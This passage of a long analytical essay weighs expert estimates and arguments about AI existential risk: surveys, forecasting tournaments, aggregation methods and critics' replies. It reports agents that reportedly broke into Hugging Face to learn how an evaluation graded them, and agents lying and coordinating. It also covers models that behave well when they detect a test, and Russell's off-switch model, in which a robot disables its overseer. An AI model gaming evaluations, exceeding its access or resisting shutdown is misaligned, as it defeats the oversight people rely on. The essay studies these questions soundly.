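| June 2024 | Hinton at METR, allowing for other views | 10–20% | Existential threat | None given |
| December 2024 | The Guardian, on the BBC interview | 10–20%, as a rise | Extinction | 30 years |
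| December 2024 | Macao News, on the same interview | Up from 10% to as much as 20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| 2025 | Hinton on CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control | None given |
| 2025 | *The Economics of p(doom)* | About 50% | p(doom) | None given |
| Undated later talk | Digital Watch's summary | 20% | Catastrophe | 20 years |

A careful estimate would be lower for a shorter period or a worse outcome. Hinton's estimate hardly changes, which suggests that he uses it to mean the danger is serious, much as other people say "a real chance". Listeners can infer that he thinks the risk is far above 1 percent, but they can't use his figure in a calculation that depends on the difference between 10 and 20 percent.

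### How to combine people who disagree

Hinton didn't say how he got from above 50 percent to 10 or 20, and the method matters a great deal when opinions are far apart. Suppose three people put the risk at 50 percent (close to Hinton's own impression), 20 percent, and 0.01 percent (near zero, like LeCun's estimate). Their average is about 23 percent.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. The three estimates become odds of 1, 0.25 and about 0.0001. The cube root of their product is 0.029, which is a probability of about 3 percent. Averaging the three probabilities directly gives a result about eight times as high, because the sceptic's degree of confidence barely affects that average.

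| Sceptic's estimate (the others stay at 50% and 20%) | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.7% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 23.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.0001% | 23.3% | 0.6% |

Averaging makes sense for somebody who thinks one of the three is right but has no idea which. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 50 percent contributes almost 17 percentage points, however sure the sceptic is. The advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people update before or after combining their estimates. If all three learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. With averaging, the order matters, and in this example updating first gives 33 percent while averaging first gives 38.

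In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that averages mislead when people's estimates of the steps leading to a catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. He calculated that the risk from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6 percent. In the online discussion of the paper, he agreed that there was also a reasonable argument for simple averages.

Averaging Hinton's 10 to 20 percent with other experts' estimates is also a mistake, because his figure already takes his more optimistic colleagues' views into account and the average would count them twice. A survey meant to combine independent opinions should use his estimate from before that adjustment, which is above 50 percent.

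### Whether governments should use these numbers

In July, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such numbers. Huang later made a blunter version of their argument when he complained about Hinton's 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to someone who doubts it, and find only three ways.

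One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No such theory exists for how companies and governments will handle AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

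Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record, a common reason to trust a forecaster, is not a good reason to trust estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone could therefore overstate every one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Under the same rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to guess high.

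Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use these estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her p(doom) of 15 percent made her a techno-optimist. They think a techno-optimist's figure would be about a thousand times smaller. If people can disagree about whether 15 percent is optimistic or an emergency, giving the number adds little to saying that some experts worry about the risk.

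Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better as an objection to using a survey average to justify a burdensome restriction than as a reason to think the risk is low. They list several reasons why forecasters might guess too high but set aside the reasons why they might guess too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle of government has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is. They also write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. One of their readers objected that uncertainty applies to both sides, and that this claim needs an estimate as much as Hinton's does.

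Defenders of forecasting add that a government can't avoid estimating the risk. If it rejects a safety rule because of the cost, it has acted as though the risk were small, even if nobody wrote down a number. Writing one down at least lets other people check the reasoning.

A rough estimate of the risk is often enough to decide on a policy. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1 percent, since 0.1 × 0.001 × $100 trillion is $10 billion. A government could reasonably conclude that the risk is above 0.1 percent without knowing whether it is 1 percent or 20 percent. If the rule cost $1 trillion, however, the risk would have to be above 10 percent, and the decision would depend on whose guess the government believed. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that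 help even if the risk is negligible. Their advice would rule out the $10 billion rule too if its only benefit were preventing the catastrophe.

A single number also leaves out what governments and companies will do in the meantime, which troubles people on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one person may give a high number because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks people could prevent it but won't. The two would want very different policies. One of the numbers that alarmed the public in September 2026 came from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), that figure assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. An estimate with a stated condition is more useful to a legislature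 than Hinton's, because it identifies what the legislature might change.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a survey that came closer to a sample of the field than Hinton's "everybody I know." Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 and kept the description of the survey vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. The survey received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent.

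Different respondents got differently worded questions about extinction.

| Probability that people answered for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

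The middle row contains the highest numbers of the three, though it should contain the lowest or close to it, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If researchers had answered from a settled view of the risk, adding a cause would not have raised their answers.

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Half of those who answered the general question said 5 percent or less. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which he reached by averaging the views of people he knew, is well above the survey's median but close to its mean.

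Newspapers reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey question had also covered permanent disempowerment, which some people would survive. The 5 percent was also a median, which newspapers presented as a shared opinion. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers hold both views, as Hinton does when he talks about AI's benefits for medicine.

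A survey that 85 percent of invitees ignore can overstate concern if worried people are more likely to respond. If people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply, 40 percent of respondents would correspond to 25 percent of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would be 18 percent, which would still be a lot of researchers to hold such a view of their own field. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* considered a threefold difference implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

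Larger surveys don't necessarily solve this. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts compares its survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues that had 53 percent more respondents but a response rate of only 4 percent. Choosing a different group can also change the answer greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers.

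Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's version of the alignment problem, the danger that an advanced machine will follow a request literally and miss its purpose. Of the respondents, 41 percent called it "a very important problem", and another 13 percent ranked it among the most important in the field. Most thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now. Respondents gave less support to Hinton's argument about control. They estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

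### A tournament and its results

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having 169 people argue with one another. The institute describes the project in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute paid participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

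Months of argument between AI experts and superforecasters changed few minds. Afterwards, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report these numbers, advise anyone who must choose between the two groups to trust the superforecasters, because earlier research found that people trained in forecasting outperform subject experts.

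That advice looked worse by mid-2025, when 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

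The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' short-term accuracy doesn't show that they were also right about extinction. Predicting test scores in 2025 evidently requires different knowledge from predicting what will happen in 2100. The result is also a reason neither to dismiss Hinton's warning because he was wrong about radiologists nor to believe it because he was right about neural networks.

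The institute also showed how much an answer can depend on its format. In 2023 it asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the second answer is 750,000 times smaller. Five percent may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might have affected their respondents, but they suspect the effect was smaller, because researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers.

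### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents' beliefs tended to cluster into two views. Some see AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and think people overstate the danger. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

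Field also asked respondents about technical terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the name for the argument about subgoals that Hinton and Russell make. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew such terms were less likely to think others overstated the danger. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

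The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the claim of overstatement was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme on the subject that also funded the survey, and they know the vocabulary from their work. People also don't need the vocabulary to accept the idea, since 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI.

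Respondents who agree on one statement can also disagree on another. While 77 percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent said that people overstate those risks. These figures total 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably want somebody to study the danger but think it is smaller than Hinton says.

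Field then ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but their beliefs hardly changed whichever text they read, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It suggests that one short reading doesn't change many experts' minds, even when they think it is well argued.

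### Whether most experts expect smarter machines within 20 years

In the BBC interview, Hinton also said that most experts in the field expected AI to become smarter than people within probably the next 20 years, or by the end of 2044. This is a claim about what experts think, so surveys can test it.

The AI Impacts survey, the best evidence available to Hinton, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of this by 2047, three years later than Hinton's estimate allowed. When the same question was asked a year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, the forecast was 2060.

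Half of the respondents were asked in what year the chance would reach 50 percent, and their answers put that 17 years away, in 2040. The others were asked what the chance would be after set numbers of years, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away, in 2057. Hinton's claim fits the first result but not the second.

In a third version of the question, respondents forecast that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the forecasts were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The respondents asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties they would not think of when asked about tasks.

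More recent forecasts don't support Hinton either. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others every month. In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

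Interpolating between those two dates gives about a 36 percent chance by the end of 2044. Multiplying by 0.8, to allow for the chance that it doesn't happen this century, leaves about 29 percent. So the typical expert on this panel thought Hinton's date was quite possible but did not expect it. The panel's test is demanding, though, because a system could be smarter than most people and still fail it because of a few occupations or because panellists were slow to agree.

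Some groups do hold the view Hinton described. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. Epoch AI says the respondents resemble junior AI professionals in the AI safety community. Hinton may have been describing the experts he talks to.

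His date could still turn out better than the experts'. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts have no track record in predicting AGI itself. They have often expected smaller advances to take longer than they did. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it took about three. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

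The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2030. GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks of about seven hours at that rate if its 50% time horizon is 40 hours and its success falls with task length as GPT-5's did.

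## How other researchers answered

Surveys show how many researchers share Hinton's and Russell's worry, but provide little information about why the others reject it. Several well-known critics explained their reasons in public, often naming Hinton or Russell. Yoshua Bengio, who once shared much of these critics' view, is the most prominent researcher to have changed his mind.

### Bengio's change of mind

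Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled that he had understood the argument but still thought AI research was good for society on balance. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

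When ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its successes impressed him more, because it had mastered language and could usually produce what looked like reasoning. GPT-4 reasoned better still, and he thought its developers had probably achieved this with more computing and data, without any new principle. He had also spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, and began to think it might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed the call for a pause. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, adjusting to this change of view took him all winter and much of the spring.

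Hinton gave the same range that spring, but later gave it only a 50% chance. Ninety percent was a lot of confidence for Bengio to have when he had just found his previous estimate wrong by decades. His surprise better supports the more modest conclusion he drew in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he argued, like Russell, that governments should start preparing before they know the date.

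Bengio also wondered why able colleagues disagreed so strongly. He thought part of the reason was that people look for reassuring arguments because it hurts to think their life's work may be destructive. This makes his own change of mind look sincere, since it brought him no comfort. But a comforting argument can still be correct, and he accepted that biases probably affected his thinking too.

Bengio has since become more alarmed. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he founded LawZero in 2025, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. This requirement goes further than Russell's demand for certification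 before release, because it would also stop companies from building a dangerous model for their own use.

### What language models lack

In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. He called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. The same month, he spoke to more than 1,000 people at Columbia University about how machines could reach human-level intelligence and still be "steerable and safe" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). So he thinks such machines are possible, but he doesn't think language models will turn into them.

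On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, Yann LeCun argued that people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing it and acting in it, and that text can't replace this. He compared the amounts of data involved. A large language model at the time had learned from about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words), or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model's text.

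Russell also compared how much data people and language models learn from, but he counted only text, and so found that the models needed far more. Neither comparison is very informative, since a byte of text and a byte of vision carry different amounts of knowledge. What a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, and children born blind still learn to reason and plan.

Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and that reliable systems would also need explicit symbols and rules. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, responded to Russell's book in the *New York Times* in 2019. She argued that a machine without the common sense to understand what people mean would not be superintelligent. That is a good reply to stories about machines that take orders too literally but, as Hinton later pointed out, a machine can understand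 people and still pursue a different goal.

Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalled that Mitchell called existential risk "ungrounded speculation", because earlier fears had proved overblown. Past false alarms are a fair reason to start out sceptical, but they become less relevant as AI systems grow less like the ones that caused them.

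Bengio's main reply, in his July 2024 essay, was that the danger depends on what a system can do, not how it does it. He also thought that a dangerous system could lack many human abilities. If an AI matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies and might get from AGI to superintelligence within months. This wouldn't require a child's grasp of the physical world, but it would require each research advance to keep speeding up the next, and researchers still dispute whether that would happen.

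LeCun later said in Seoul, on 12 October 2026, that current AI merely replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). The exception for software matters here because an AI would use software to improve other AIs and to attack computers. LeCun still told the same audience that an AI takeover was science fiction, because AI improves gradually in many fields and no system will suddenly dominate people. He still wants a new kind of AI that can predict what will happen in its surroundings.

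Mitchell's explanation of chatbots' bad behaviour also needs no new assumptions. In a July 2025 column in *Science*, she attributed their lies to training that makes them play human roles and please the people who rate them, not to intentions of their own. Her explanation may well be right, but it resembles Russell's account of how models could acquire human goals, which he considered a reason for alarm.

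Marcus is harder to place because he doubts that language models will lead to AGI but thinks they are dangerous, partly because they are unreliable. He signed the 2023 call for a pause and told the Senate that AI needed its own regulator. In August 2026 he attacked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular account of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Patel had written of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed a complaint by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to Patel's language.

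### Goals and the drive to dominate

LeCun's second objection would apply even to a superintelligent machine. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people wrongly equate intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun noted that orangutans are intelligent but solitary, and don't try to dominate one another. Russell replied online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

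Russell replied with a small mathematical model of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In the model, success is worth 1, and there is a probability *p* that a person switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves her alone, its expected payoff is 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables her without penalty, its payoff from doing so is 1. The robot therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no built-in survival instinct.

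Zador objected that people would retaliate. If the robot still fails with probability *r* after pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot presses only if *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun objected that designers would add a penalty for harming people, and he compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes. With a penalty of *c*, pressing is worth 1 − *c*, so any *c* larger than *p* stops the robot.

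The arithmetic supports LeCun's position for any harm the designers have thought of, but not for other harms, because a robot that may not hurt the person can still lock the door or talk her out of using the off switch. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot might simply put a force field around its off switch, which he meant as a harmless alternative to killing people. Russell answered that this was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

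LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that its owners can add new penalties when it misbehaves. He said a second machine, built only to stop rogue machines, would defeat them if it had equal computing power. He added that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. But the example also helps LeCun, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, which it could do because the system didn't resist.

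Both men were discussing machines whose objective somebody writes down. Bengio's 2024 essay is about systems that learn their behaviour and receive their limits in ordinary language. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and some safety rules. If the AI can easily reach the goal within any reasonable reading of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has a reason to search for a reading that permits what it needs, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. A more capable AI will find more of them. Bengio added that a machine could also acquire a dangerous goal more simply, if somebody gave it one on purpose.

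Researchers on both sides discussed the July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in a badly designed enclosure (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that agents had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

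Bengio's description is better, because OpenAI wanted a test result and did not ask for an attack on another company. LeCun is right that this doesn't amount to a drive to dominate, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree with him that known methods would have prevented it. But LeCun's explanation undermines his earlier argument. In 2019 he said Russell's scenario required people clever enough to build superintelligence yet "ridiculously stupid" about safeguards. In 2026 he said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, people can build very capable systems and still leave out safeguards.

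### Harms that already exist

Other researchers objected to what the warnings left out. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had described language models as "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper about the models' harms. On 31 March 2023, days after the call for a pause, they replied that the call focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They called for rules on transparency and accountability for the companies that build and use AI.

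One of these co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, directed this criticism at Hinton. In an Associated Press report that Fortune published in May 2023, she said it was a privilege to skip over discrimination, hate and non-consensual pornography and worry about something more distant. She was also upset that he hadn't spoken out at Google after it ousted Gebru in 2020. Google later forced Mitchell out too. Hinton told CNN the week of the report that Gebru's concerns were not as existentially serious as his own.

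By 2024 Hinton did discuss nearer harms in his talks, though he ranked an AI takeover above them. His ranking combines a guess about how likely a takeover is with a judgement about how much worse extinction is than other harms. Someone could accept his guess and still give priority to people AI is hurting now, because their injuries are certain and the remedies are known.

Bengio was asked to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention from human rights. In July 2024 he answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet because child labour also needs attention. He argued that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about human rights both want governments to regulate AI, so their quarrel mostly helps companies that want no regulation. One experiment found that warnings about catastrophe did not draw the public's attention away from other harms, but legislators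 may behave differently, since they have time for only a few bills.

The journalist Alex Reisner heard Bengio speak at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about AI that might one day deceive its creators or sway public opinion for political ends. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes Reisner's complaint that Bengio didn't mention how fake videos already affect public debate. Bender has kept to her position, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of superintelligence as two kinds of hype.

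Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave the objection a new form in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argued that investigators who call OpenAI's agents "rogue" risk helping the company defend itself, and should look at management's decisions instead of the model's behaviour. The warning about language is fair, but investigators can look at both. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even if the owner never wanted the dog to bite. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI companies can likewise be liable for behaviour they didn't want, but add that making them liable doesn't show how to prevent the next incident.

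### Who gains from the warnings

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, suspected a commercial motive. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with free, openly published models. He said their lobbyists used fear of extinction to argue for rules that would hurt those models. LeCun made a similar accusation that month against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both men later used the argument against California's 2024 safety bill.

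Ng's theory didn't fit Hinton, who replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, or Russell, who had no AI company to protect. It could still apply to the executives who signed the extinction statement with them. Money also doesn't explain who is on which side. Hinton had invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that such fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. LeCun's employer, Meta, published the weights of its models and stood to lose from the rules he opposed.

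Ng's point about the rules is stronger than his point about motives. A $5 million safety audit costs 0.05 percent of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 50 percent for a start-up with $10 million. Legislators can avoid this by exempting weaker models, as Hinton, Russell and their co-authors proposed in *Science*. But an exemption doesn't help developers who want to publish a highly capable model. They can't recall published weights or watch what people do with them, so a duty to be able to shut the model down works as a ban on publishing it. Bengio answers that nobody can repair a published model after finding a flaw either, and that elected governments should decide where to draw the line.

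After a conversation in June 2023, Ng and Hinton announced that they both thought AI models understand the world and that scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks. But Ng hasn't moved towards Hinton's view of those risks. In a July 2025 talk to company founders, he called the idea of accidental extinction ridiculous and said it made certain businesses look more powerful.

LeCun now explains the executives' warnings differently than he did in 2023. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that telling people AI could kill them all was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes what he says, which makes the warnings look less like a strategy. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood the suspicion of a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.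 Such confirmation is the right answer to doubts about motive, at least for the incidents, but it isn't possible for a forecast.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued against using risk probabilities in policy, set out a fuller alternative in April 2025. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

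Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around production lines. AI also faces obstacles where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero could master a board game in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars have needed two decades, because nobody can let them crash millions of times to learn. One hospital tool seemed good at predicting sepsis but later missed two thirds of the cases. It had learned from data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the disease.

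The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated productivity gain was 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about a quarter in the hours when people used AI, so the total was small more because people used the tools so little than because the tools were weak.

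Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compared it to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path better. They also doubted that anybody would give power to a system that takes orders too literally. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This argument works for a machine that fails openly but is weaker for one that behaves well because it detects a test, as recent models increasingly can. Their essay called this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", but engineers might not solve it in time.

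Slow adoption also doesn't limit what a model can do before its release. The essay said the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant because risks come mainly from deployment. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer had adopted them. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan had summed up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

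Kapoor and Narayanan have revised their views more openly than the other critics. In September 2026 they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for better ways to control agents. But they would rather spend money on controls than on alignment, and they still think each danger needs its own defence.

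They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and people caught them while they were still far from causing serious harm. But the known incidents don't include any that were hidden well enough to escape notice, so they can't show that people will always notice in time.

The essay recommended a policy of resilience, which means strengthening the places where harm would happen. For example, email filters can stop phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and companies that sell genetic material can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) answers a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far. He thinks AI is different because it keeps gaining dangerous abilities in new fields,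 and that this justifies limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by pointing to the downsides of such powers. His objection is still serious, because defences take time to build and people have to know which ones they need.

### What a scientist's authority covers

Hinton's prizes show that he understands neural networks, but his warning also includes claims about companies, governments and wars, subjects in which he has no special training. Bengio conceded in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that estimating the risk takes a background in several fields, not just AI.

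Somebody might reach a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by multiplying an 80 percent chance that AI surpasses people, a 50 percent chance that it then seeks control, and a 25 percent chance that institutions fail to stop it. A political scientist who put the last figure at 5 percent would get a total of 2 percent, without disputing anything about neural networks. Hinton's mistake about radiologists was largely a misjudgment of institutions rather than of neural networks.

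The critics also make claims that go beyond AI research. LeCun's confidence that nobody would build a powerful machine without safeguards was a claim about organisations, and Ng's theory about lobbying is a claim about politics. The Turing Award doesn't distinguish the two sides either, because LeCun shared it with Hinton and Bengio.

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He also questions the authority of many of the young employees who raise the alarm, saying they aren't really engineers and come from philosophy and the humanities. If engineers know too little about society and philosophers know too little about engineering, nobody is qualified to judge the risk, including those who dismiss it. It makes more sense to ask which step of the argument a person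 knows about. Hinton is worth listening to on whether copies of a model can pool what they learn, but an accident investigator may know more about whether regulators will notice a failing company.

### Facts, values and remedies

More evidence would settle some of these disputes, but only in part.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
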